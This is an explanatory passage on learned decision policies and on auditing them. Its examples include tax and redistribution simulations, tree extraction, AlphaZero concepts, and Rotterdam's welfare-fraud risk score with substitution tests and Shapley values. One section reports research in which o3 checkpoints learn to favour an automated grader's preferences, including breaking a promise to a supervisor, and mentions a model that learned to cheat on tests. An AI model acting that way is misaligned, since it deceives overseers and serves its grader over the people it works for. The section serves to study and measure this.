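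| Action and borrower | $\gamma=0.9$ a month | $\gamma=0.8$ a month |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, anybody | £300 | £300 |
| Instalments, stable work | £359 | £233 |
| Instalments, unstable work | £136 | £122 |

For the same borrowers with the same files, the best policy depends on $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, it offers instalments to people with stable work and makes demands of the rest, so job stability is a decision criterion. With $\gamma=0.8$, it makes demands of everybody, and job stability has no effect.

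Suppose the lender keeps $\gamma=0.8$ but subtracts £100 from the reward whenever a demand takes a borrower's rent money. Such a demand is then worth £200, less than the £233 from instalments. The penalty therefore makes the rent date a criterion in the policy, which now gives borrowers with stable work instalments when their rent is due.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) let a policy of this kind set income tax. Their simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers earn much more per house than others. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The tax planner, also a neural network, can observe the workers' trades but not their skill. It sets the marginal tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

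Each worker tries to maximise a utility that rises with coins $C$, at a diminishing rate, and falls with labour $L$:

$$u=\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L$$

The planner's reward is the change in social welfare at each step. Zheng and colleagues tried two definitions of welfare. One is an average of the workers' utilities, with more weight on workers with low pre-tax incomes, and the other is equality multiplied by productivity. Neither the planner nor the workers learned from examples of human decisions, though people designed the economy, the tax brackets and both definitions.

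Training the workers and the planner at once is unstable, because every change in the tax rates changes the workers' incentives. Zheng and colleagues therefore exposed the workers to highly random taxes first, so that they could respond to a wide range of rates before the planner began to learn.

In the economy with four workers, the planner put the highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. The human-designed schedules it was compared with either rose or fell with income. Part of the learned pattern has a plausible explanation. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins goes up, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the poorest workers earn less, although they never reach that bracket. Zheng and colleagues say that the economies are too complex for an intuitive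 explanation of the schedules as a whole. They take the differences between the economies' schedules as evidence that the method adapts. That may be right, but a finance ministry would find it hard to defend a tax rate on those grounds.

The strongest alternative was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the income distribution and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a much simpler economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner set almost the same taxes as the formula. In the full simulation with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 8% on weighted utility and 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The comparison gave the formula an advantage, because Zheng and colleagues searched for the response figure that made it perform best (about 3) instead of using the 0.87 that an ordinary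 regression would have given.

The two definitions of welfare used as rewards led to similar tax schedules with four workers, but to clearly different ones with ten. High earners learned to exploit the learned schedules by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets, which did not happen under a schedule modelled on US federal tax.

All these gains come from simulations of four or ten perfectly self-interested workers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen definition of welfare and on people responding only in the ways the simulation allows. The simulated workers can't emigrate or fall ill. Zheng and colleagues say that the results are not ready for real policy, and a follow-up that fits the same framework to data, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and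 Robust Policy Design* (2021), explicitly states that its authors don't endorse using the learned policies for policymaking.

### A redistribution rule trained on votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind rewarded their policy for winning votes instead of defining welfare.

Four people play ten rounds of an investment game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Everyone decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among the players. If the rule splits the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so each person does better by keeping their coins even though the group does best when everyone contributes. After playing under two different rules, the players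 vote for the one they want in a final, paid round.

Training on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues first collected data from real games and trained networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used a policy-gradient method to search for the sharing rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. The team tested the rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. The training data included a great deal of human behaviour but no examples of how to share money.

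The learned policy pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute, so a player who gives 2 out of 2 counts as much as one who gives 10 out of 10. Anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins gets almost nothing. Because the policy does not depend on earlier rounds, Koster and colleagues could plot it as a surface, with the contributions of richer and poorer players on two axes and the richer player's share as the height. They interpret it as a mixture of political traditions that makes up for unequal starting points and punishes free riders.

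| Rival rule | How it shares the fund | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66% |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By fraction of own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Trained on simulated players who only maximise their income | Mainly to poorer players, if endowments are unequal | 57% |
| Human referees | By their own judgement | 63% |

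The referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of what they had. The rule trained on income-maximising players failed because it neglected the richest player, who soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less.

The learned rule's narrowest win, over the liberal egalitarian rule, matters most for judging what learning added, because the liberal egalitarian rule already adjusts for unequal endowments. Where inequality was greatest, the learned rule got 47% against it, a statistical tie.

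Koster and colleagues warn that a policy trained on majority votes can sacrifice a minority. Their game makes that danger hard to see, because the poorer players always outnumber the rich one unless everyone starts equal. The game also doesn't model need. Players who contribute little do so by choice, but a benefit claimant who contributes nothing may be unable to work, and this rule would treat the two alike. Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to design policies for people to consider, and they reject "AI government".

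### Lending, debt collection and public services

Real-world use is much harder to document than experiments. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, few applications have reached production, and those few control narrow components.

The clearest case in debt collection is a system at New York State's tax department for choosing how to pursue unpaid taxes. Abe, Melville and colleagues reported on it in 2010 in *Optimizing debt collections using constrained reinforcement learning*. Researchers still cite the paper, for instance in *Everyone is unique* (2026), a study of software that negotiates with debtors.

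Newer work relies on simulation. *JUBILEE* (2026) is a benchmark for judging collection policies, and *DECODE* (2026) is a related one for decisions made in sequence. In both, a program generates the loan records and the rewards. They are no evidence of how real debtors fare, but they address a real obstacle. A lender can't responsibly let an untrained policy experiment on people in arrears, so it has to estimate from old records how a new policy would have done. For a single decision, the basic estimate is

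$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

where $\mu$ is the old policy. If staff used to phone 10% of a certain kind of borrower and the new policy would phone all of them, each phoned case counts ten times and the others count zero. If staff never phoned such borrowers, the records can't show what a call would have achieved. The estimate also goes wrong if staff acted on something that isn't in the file, as with the child-protection hotline. A simulator lets researchers compute a policy's true value and compare the estimate with it.

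*From Rules to Rewards* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to decentralised lending, in which software on a blockchain does the work of a bank. The policy sets interest rates, and an example reward weighs available funds against bad debt. Its methods include behaviour cloning, which imitates past decisions, and a hybrid that combines imitation with reward. A system described as reinforcement learning may therefore still reproduce patterns in past decisions, so anyone assessing it needs to ask which method its builders used.

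The welfare and court models described so far, including the British advances model and COMPAS, learn from labels, and the action is then determined by staff or a fixed threshold. It has not been established whether any welfare office or court uses a policy trained on reward. New York's system comes closest because it is a public body's tool for acting on individuals.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

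If such a policy did reach a benefits office, somebody would have to work out what it does. One approach is to train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, call their algorithm VIPER. It starts from a trained network and its $Q$ values and works as follows:

1. Let the network act, and record each state along with the action it chose.
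2. Give each recorded state the weight $\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, which is the cost of the worst possible mistake there.
3. Draw a training set in proportion to those weights and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Let the tree act, record the states that it gets into, and label each with the action the network would have taken.
5. Add these to the data and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

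Step 4 is needed because a small mistake by the tree soon leads to situations that never arose under the network. Step 2 directs the tree's limited number of questions to the cases where the decision matters most. For the invented lender with $\gamma=0.9$, a borrower with stable work has a weight of £59 and one with unstable work a weight of £164, so a mistake about the borrower with unstable work counts for more when VIPER fits the tree.

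In the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes (questions and answers together) matched the network's perfect score of 21. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. On a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

A tree can score perfectly and still behave differently from the network it was extracted from. For a simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 31 nodes that earned every available reward in testing. They then used a program that checks logical formulas to search for a starting position from which the tree could lose, and it found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail there. Someone reading the tree to understand the network would have found a flaw that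 the network didn't have, and a tree can presumably also lack a flaw that the network has. It is safest to use the tree itself in place of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended, because the tree is what people have checked.

Size is a further problem. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people cannot work through a deep tree's calculations themselves, even though each path in it is an explicit rule. VIPER's trees are also larger than they need to be for the performance they reach, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). A tree's rules are also only as readable as its inputs. The Pong network worked from images, but its tree used seven named quantities, such as the ball's position and speed, which the researchers had extracted for it. A tree fitted to PRAGMA's embeddings would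 have to test unnamed numbers, for example whether the 212th exceeds 0.4.

### Concepts from a chess program

When the inputs are too raw for a decision tree, researchers can examine the network's internal computations. The best-studied example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which learned entirely by playing against itself.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used the linear probes described earlier to test the network, on positions from human games, for facts such as whether a player is in check. They found many human concepts, at least in part. For many of these, the probes did badly on the untrained network and began to succeed only after about 32,000 training steps, so the concepts came from self-play. The convergence on human ideas was incomplete, since the match between AlphaZero's activity and a conventional chess program's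 measure of threats improved at first, then weakened as AlphaZero grew stronger. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that such probes show correlation, not causation.

Probes also need somebody to name the concept first. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people don't have yet. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with worse lines that it had considered, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activity $z$ that separates them:

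$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

The plus sign marks the preferred line, the minus sign marks a rejected one, and $t$ counts moves ahead. Minimising the sum of absolute values keeps most entries of $v$ at zero. As printed, $v=0$ satisfies the condition, so a working version must require a positive margin. This step uses no human labels.

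Most directions found this way are useless, so they go through two filters. The first tests whether a concept can be taught. An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero trains on positions that illustrate the concept, which is kept if this student then picks AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second compares how well $v$ can be rebuilt from activity recorded on AlphaZero's own games and on human games, and keeps only concepts that fit AlphaZero's games better. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

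Schut and colleagues checked that such directions influence play by strengthening directions for known strategic themes inside the network, which then solved more puzzles on those themes. Deleting a direction from a credit embedding and measuring how the score changes gives the same kind of evidence.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, and their combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But there was no comparison group who practised on unrelated puzzles, the two sets may have differed in difficulty, and "correct" meant agreeing with AlphaZero.

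The concepts the grandmasters learned are also hard to put into words. In one position, most players would press their attack by capturing with a rook, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, and say that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying. An expert might similarly learn from examples to anticipate a lending policy's decisions and still be unable to tell an applicant why the policy rejected them.

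### When the policy learns to please its grader

A policy can earn full reward in training for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. This is the same kind of shortcut as in the star-and-moon example, but learned from reward instead of labels.

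For a language model, the shortcut can be the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A model that works out what the grader wants will behave exactly like one that serves its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a behaviour $f$ and another party, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies do $f$:

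$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

$R$ is the rate of the behaviour, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The two preferences need to conflict, because a model told only what the grader prefers might assume that users prefer it too.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then cannot finish its coding task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and 9% of the time if they described the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points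 over the run. The late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did on harmless matters of coding style, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

The method has passed some checks. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes three models that the researchers trained to please users, the grader and leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each model was trained to please, but on three other tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. An outside group had trained another model on coding tasks until it learned to cheat on the tests. That model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

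The evidence on o3 comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and it doesn't show how the released model behaves. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version keep its promise more often than it had before reading either. But the rise over training is hard to dismiss. Højmark and colleagues tested several other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounts for it.

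A small collection policy with a dozen inputs can exploit a badly chosen reward, but it cannot represent its grader. The risk that a model learns to please its grader applies to language models that handle cases. If a benefits department trained one on its reviewers' ratings, the model might learn to write files that reviewers approve of even when it had handled the case badly, and a test scored by the same reviewers would not reveal the problem.

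## Testing a risk score by changing its inputs

Anyone with a copy of a scoring model can test it by changing one fact about a person, running the model again and checking whether the score changes. The tester doesn't have to interpret the model's internal numbers, which they would have to do with an embedding. But they need realistic cases as well as the model, and public bodies rarely release either. One of the most detailed published tests of this kind is of a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to find welfare fraud.

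### Rotterdam's model

Roughly 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture to give each of them a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score, treated the top tenth as high risk and investigated about 1,000 people a year from the top of the list. Some had to send in bank statements. Others received home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Claimants could lose part of their benefit or face a large repayment demand over a small error.

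The model learned from data on people the city had already investigated. They were labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", and the "fraud" label included innocent mistakes. The model used 315 inputs about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationship history, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance.

Its design is a gradient boosting machine, which is a series of small decision trees. Rotterdam's had 500, each with up to nine questions. Training fits every new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left, and the final score is

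$$s(x)=\sigma\left(\sum_{m=1}^{500}h_m(x)\right)$$

where $h_m(x)$ is the value that tree $m$ gives to person $x$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A reader can follow any one of these trees, but not the combined effect of up to 4,500 questions.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years getting what it needed to test the model. It sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam agreed to hand over the model file. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The reporters found real rows of data in the code behind the charts, where the city had included them by accident. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. They also had no fraud labels, which limited what the reporters could test.

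Few outsiders get a lucky break like this. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) contrasts it with a case in Michigan, where a fraud-detection system with a 93% error rate automatically denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people who qualified. Ten years after the system launched, a lawyer who represents some of them was still unsure whether he had seen the algorithm.

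### Comparing groups as they are

The simplest test compares how often the model flags two groups. If $d=1$ means that the model flags a person and $G$ is the person's group, the groups are treated alike in this sense when

$$P(d=1\mid G=1)=P(d=1\mid G=0)$$

Lighthouse Reports scored everyone in the training data and counted the highest-scoring 10% as flagged. About 17% of parents were flagged, or about 1.7 times the overall rate. People with financial problems were also flagged at 1.7 times the overall rate, and were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people without them.

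As with the lender's two postcodes, such a gap doesn't show that the model uses the trait, because parents in Rotterdam may differ from other claimants in many of the 315 inputs.

### The substitution test

To isolate one trait, Lighthouse Reports altered the data. For sex, the procedure was as follows:

1. Copy the whole dataset and set everyone in the copy to "man".
2. Make another copy and set everyone to "woman".
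3. Run both copies through the model with the other inputs unchanged.
4. Compare each person's two scores, and count how many people in each copy exceed the threshold.

The average effect on the score is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(1,c_i)-s(0,c_i)\right]$$

where $c_i$ stands for all the other facts about person $i$. An input with thousands of possible values, such as days at the current address, needs several copies. The reporters set it to 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days. They chose exact values over ranges because a tree splits people at an exact cut-off, which could fall in the middle of a range.

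| Trait | Comparing groups as they are | Substitution test |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher, and 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Parents | Over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 when everyone has one child |
| Dutch language requirement not passed | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely as someone who passed 720 days ago |
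| Poor Dutch on all language inputs | – | 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as someone with strong Dutch |
| Age | Scores fall as age rises | Average score ranges from 0.45 to 0.559 |

Having a child has little effect on the score by itself. Most of the gap between parents and other people comes from facts that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Changing sex alone from male to female raises the score by about twice the gap between real women and real men, so women's other characteristics, possibly including better Dutch, must partly offset the effect. In an artificial dataset that Lighthouse Reports generated as a check, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, but the substitution test still showed that being a woman raised the score. Someone who looked only at flag rates could have concluded that the model favoured women.

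About 11.3% of the all-women copy scored above the threshold, compared with 9.0% of the all-men copy. The effect of sex was only 0.02, against 0.109 for age, but many people's scores lie close to the threshold, so a small shift was enough to produce this difference.

Rotterdam's own list of how important each input was to the model would have been a poor substitute for these tests, because the importance scores don't show whether an input raises or lowers a person's risk. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of the list. Age scores 100, the time since the city imposed a language requirement scores 15.15, and being a woman scores 9.90, ranking nineteenth.

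van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have found the bias before using the model, simply by reading the list of inputs. Hardly any concern what a claimant did, and the list omits obvious facts such as how much benefit the person received. They are right that reading the list is cheap and can be done early. It can't show how much an input matters, though, and deleting the suspicious ones is only a partial cure. In 2021 Rotterdam removed sex and several language inputs but kept "age at first childbirth", which it calculated from the mother's age. A model could use that as a proxy for sex.

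### Combinations of traits

The risk score has 315 inputs, so nobody can test every combination. Lighthouse Reports instead built a few profiles, based on traits that had individually raised scores and on interviews with people the city had investigated.

One profile is a mother with two children, a two-year relationship and 500 days of financial problems. When the reporters gave these traits to everyone in the data, the model flagged almost three times as many people as when they gave everyone the opposite traits and made them men. Another profile is a migrant man with poor Dutch who shares a home with three others in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background. More than 16% of people exceeded the threshold when given his traits. A migrant mother, who combines traits from both profiles, was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch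 man, and over 26% of people exceeded the threshold when given her traits.

These results show how much several modest penalties can raise a score when combined. They don't show how the model treated a typical migrant mother, because the reporters deliberately chose traits that raise the score. The penalty for one trait can also depend on a person's other traits. Being a woman raised the average score by 0.022 for people without children and by 0.018 for parents.

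### What the missing labels leave open

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found that the model was 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. In a random sample of claimants, the city found that about 21% had broken a rule. If the 50% refers to that rate, about 32 of every 100 people flagged had broken a rule, often by mistake, and the other 68 were investigated although they had broken none. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's error curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the gain was small for a system that used so much sensitive information.

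Without the labels, the reporters could not calculate a false positive rate for any group or check whether women and men with the same score had broken the rules equally often. Young claimants may really make more reporting errors, in which case age would help to predict them. The substitution test shows that the model used age, sex and language as decision criteria, whatever the true rates are, but not whether those criteria made the predictions more accurate.

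The labels alone would not have settled the question, because people entered the data in different ways. Some were chosen at random, while others came from anonymous tips or from campaigns against particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had a fraud label, more than twice the rate in the random sample. Suppose tips uncover more fraud than campaigns do, and more women than men enter the data through tips. A model trained on those cases would associate women with fraud even if both sexes broke the rules equally often. A fair comparison needs the randomly selected cases, which the reporters could not identify.

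The data also included only 52 people under 27. It would have included about 880 if it had matched the welfare population. Age was the model's most important input, but there was very little evidence for its effect on the youngest claimants.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had found similar bias. It had changed its selection of inputs four times before abandoning the model. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned that using fluency in Dutch as an input might lead to discrimination, and the city executive accepted all the recommendations in the office's report on algorithms, *gekleurde technologie* (2021). Rotterdam later concluded that its language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

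### Dividing a score among its inputs

A claimant with a high score may want to know how much each fact contributed. Substitution tests don't give a simple answer, because the effect of one fact can depend on another.

A hypothetical model scores people on two traits, poor language skills and youth. The score is 0.10 for a person with neither, 0.18 with poor language skills only, 0.14 with youth only and 0.30 with both. For someone with both, removing poor language skills lowers the score by 0.16, and removing youth lowers it by 0.12. These reductions add up to 0.28, although the person's score is only 0.20 higher than that of someone with neither trait. The two traits reinforce each other, adding an extra 0.08 when both are present, and the substitution tests count that 0.08 twice.

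How much a trait raises a risk score can depend on which traits were added before it. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to deal with this problem when dividing a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a risk score, his method adds the traits one at a time, measures how much each raises the score, and averages each trait's effect over every possible order.

| Order | Language adds | Youth adds |
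|---|---|---|
| Language, then youth | 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 | 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 |
| Youth, then language | 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Language receives 0.12 and youth 0.08, which together make 0.20. In general, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(S_i^R)\right]$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $R$ runs over all $d!$ orders, $S_i^R$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ are known.

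*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, explains that this formula is attractive because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole difference, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes $v$ gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. Applying the formula directly takes a lot of computation, since $v$ needs a value for every subset of inputs, and Rotterdam's 315 inputs have about $7\times10^{94}$ subsets. For models made of decision trees, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to avoid going through every subset.

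An input's Shapley value can differ from how much the score would change if that input changed. In the example, language has a Shapley value of 0.12, but a young person's score would fall by 0.16 if their Dutch improved. Sarpong and Commey found this confusion in published work, along with the stronger claim that an input with a large share causes the outcome in the real world. That claim doesn't follow, because poor Dutch can raise a fraud score without making anyone commit fraud.

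Different methods for explaining the same prediction often disagree. One study compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between their orderings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 means identical orderings. There is also evidence that a model's builder can make explanations misrepresent what the model does.

### What to do with a missing input

A model needs all its inputs to produce a score, so computing $v(S)$ means filling in the inputs that are not in $S$. The formula does not specify how to do this. In the language example, the missing traits took a fixed starting value. Two other methods are more common in practice. The marginal (or interventional) version uses values from randomly chosen people, while the conditional (or observational) version uses values from people who have the same values for the inputs in $S$.

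The example of the lender with two postcodes shows the difference. The lender's better model gives a borrower with unstable work a risk of 32%, compared with an average of 12.5% across all 2,000 borrowers. For such a borrower in postcode A, the difference to divide among the model's inputs is 19.5 percentage points.

In the marginal version, learning the postcode never changes the score, so postcode gets nothing and job stability gets all 19.5 points. In the conditional version, learning that someone lives in A raises their expected risk from 12.5% to 20%, because more people there have unstable work. Postcode adds 7.5 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets the average, 3.75, even though it has no weight in the model. Job stability gets the remaining 15.75.

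Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version of the Shapley value depends on the purpose. They recommend the marginal version for explaining a lender's decision, since it credits only inputs that the model uses. To test this, they trained a logistic model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by each version. They then replaced up to ten inputs with their average values, in order of rank. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

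That result was close to guaranteed, because the marginal Shapley value for a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the input's weight, $x_i$ its value and $\mu_i$ its average. This is exactly how far the log-odds move when someone sets the input to its average. The advice still seems sound for someone who wants to know how the lender's model used their data.

The conditional version is more useful for finding proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional version gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs. An auditor could apply the same method to ethnic origin even if the model does not use it as an input, whereas a substitution test would have nothing to change. The auditor would need to know people's ethnic origin, and a positive result would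 show that the scores carry information about it without showing why.

### People who do not exist

Changing one input while keeping the rest can create a person who could not exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model still returns a score for such a person, but nothing in its training determined what that score should be. The marginal Shapley value has the same problem because it combines some of one person's inputs with the rest of another's.

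The distortion can be serious. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines a related method, permutation, in which an analyst shuffles one input's values among all the people and measures how much worse the predictions become. The test data has ten inputs, two of them correlated, and the researchers set the weights themselves, so they know the correct ranking. The paper concludes that permutation is misleading when an analyst uses a flexible learning method on correlated inputs. This combination is usual in work with welfare records.

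Lighthouse Reports avoided outright contradictions by changing linked inputs together. For example, a person recorded as a parent must have at least one child. The reporters found more than 130 rules of this sort in the city's code and data. They also changed the nine yes-or-no columns for district of residence as a group.

Such rules exclude impossible combinations but allow unlikely ones, such as a person over 60 with a young child. Most combinations of sex with other facts are ordinary, so the result for sex is probably reliable. The result from making everyone a 28-year-old mother is less reliable, because the model's training data included few young people and the altered data gives that age to claimants whose other records reflect decades of adult life. More than 28% of people exceeded the threshold in that test, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

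### How correlated inputs share credit

Suppose the invented model gets a third input, an exact copy of the language column. For every real person the scores stay the same. In the conditional version, knowing either language column is as good as knowing both, so $v$ is 0.18 for one or both of them and 0.30 for youth with either. The Shapley values become

$$\phi_{\text{youth}}=\tfrac{1}{3}(0.04)+\tfrac{2}{3}(0.12)\approx0.093$$

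$$\phi_{\text{language}}=\phi_{\text{copy}}=\tfrac{1}{3}(0.08)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.16)\approx0.053$$

Youth now has the largest share, which language had before. Even added together, the two language columns come to 0.107 instead of the earlier 0.12. This calculation comes from Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore reach different figures, depending on whether the auditor counts a sensitive trait and its perfect proxy as one input or two.

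The marginal version has a different weakness. If two columns are identical, training might put all the weight on one of them or split it equally, and each person's prediction would be the same either way. But the marginal values follow the weights, so one column could be assigned all of the pair's importance or half of it, depending on how training happened to split the weight.

Rotterdam's model had about 20 inputs on language. In the city's ranking of inputs by importance, spoken Dutch is 49th and having met the language requirement is 44th, both well below being a woman. But when Lighthouse Reports changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, the effect was far larger than that of sex. Testing one input at a time, or reading down a ranked list, can easily miss a criterion that is spread over many inputs.

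### Keeping altered cases realistic

Borgonovo and colleagues propose three methods that keep altered cases close to real ones. The most direct one first converts every input to a standard bell-curve scale, which keeps the new values within the range of the data. It then predicts the input being tested from all the others and shuffles only the part that the prediction missed. The researchers prove that the altered cases have the same distribution as the real ones if a statistical model called the Gaussian copula describes how the inputs are related. A related method generates "knockoffs", artificial versions of the inputs that preserve their correlations.

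The remaining method changes an input only slightly. To measure the effect of age, for instance, an analyst could take people whose actual age is between 30 and 32, score each of them at both ages, and do the same for every other two-year band. This works well for age or days at an address, but it helps little with sex, which has no values in between.

Shuffling only the part of an input that the others can't predict measures what that input adds beyond them, which can mislead an investigation of discrimination. If the rest of a claimant's file almost reveals their sex, little remains to shuffle, and sex will look unimportant even if the model gives it a lot of weight. An ordinary substitution test would detect that weight, but it would also involve some unrealistic hypothetical people.

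Conditional Shapley values also avoid impossible combinations of inputs, but they require an estimate of which values are realistic. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) offers two ways to do this. One trains a second model to generate plausible values for the missing inputs, and the other trains a model to estimate $v(S)$ directly. Both require an additional model, which may be wrong and needs checking. The paper also shows that the usual assumption of uncorrelated inputs can hide a model's dependence on sensitive traits.

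Recent releases of widely used software packages calculate the marginal version of Shapley feature importance by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Packages for the conditional version exist, but the paper finds that two leading ones give no confidence intervals with established guarantees, so users can't tell how much an estimate might change with different data.

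Another proposal uses knowledge of causes. If one input influences another, the analyst can restrict the Shapley average to orders in which the cause comes first. For the borrower in postcode A, postcode gets 7.5 points if it comes first and none if job stability does. Kumar and colleagues see this sensitivity to prior beliefs as a significant limitation. But the method does require the analyst to state those beliefs, whereas averaging over both orders gives postcode 3.75 points without anyone having to defend that figure.

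Because no single figure is enough for a model like Rotterdam's, the most informative tests report three: the gap between groups before any inputs are changed, the effect of changing a trait together with everything logically tied to it, and the number of real people who resemble the altered cases. A report that includes Shapley values should also state which version it uses.

### A national child-welfare model

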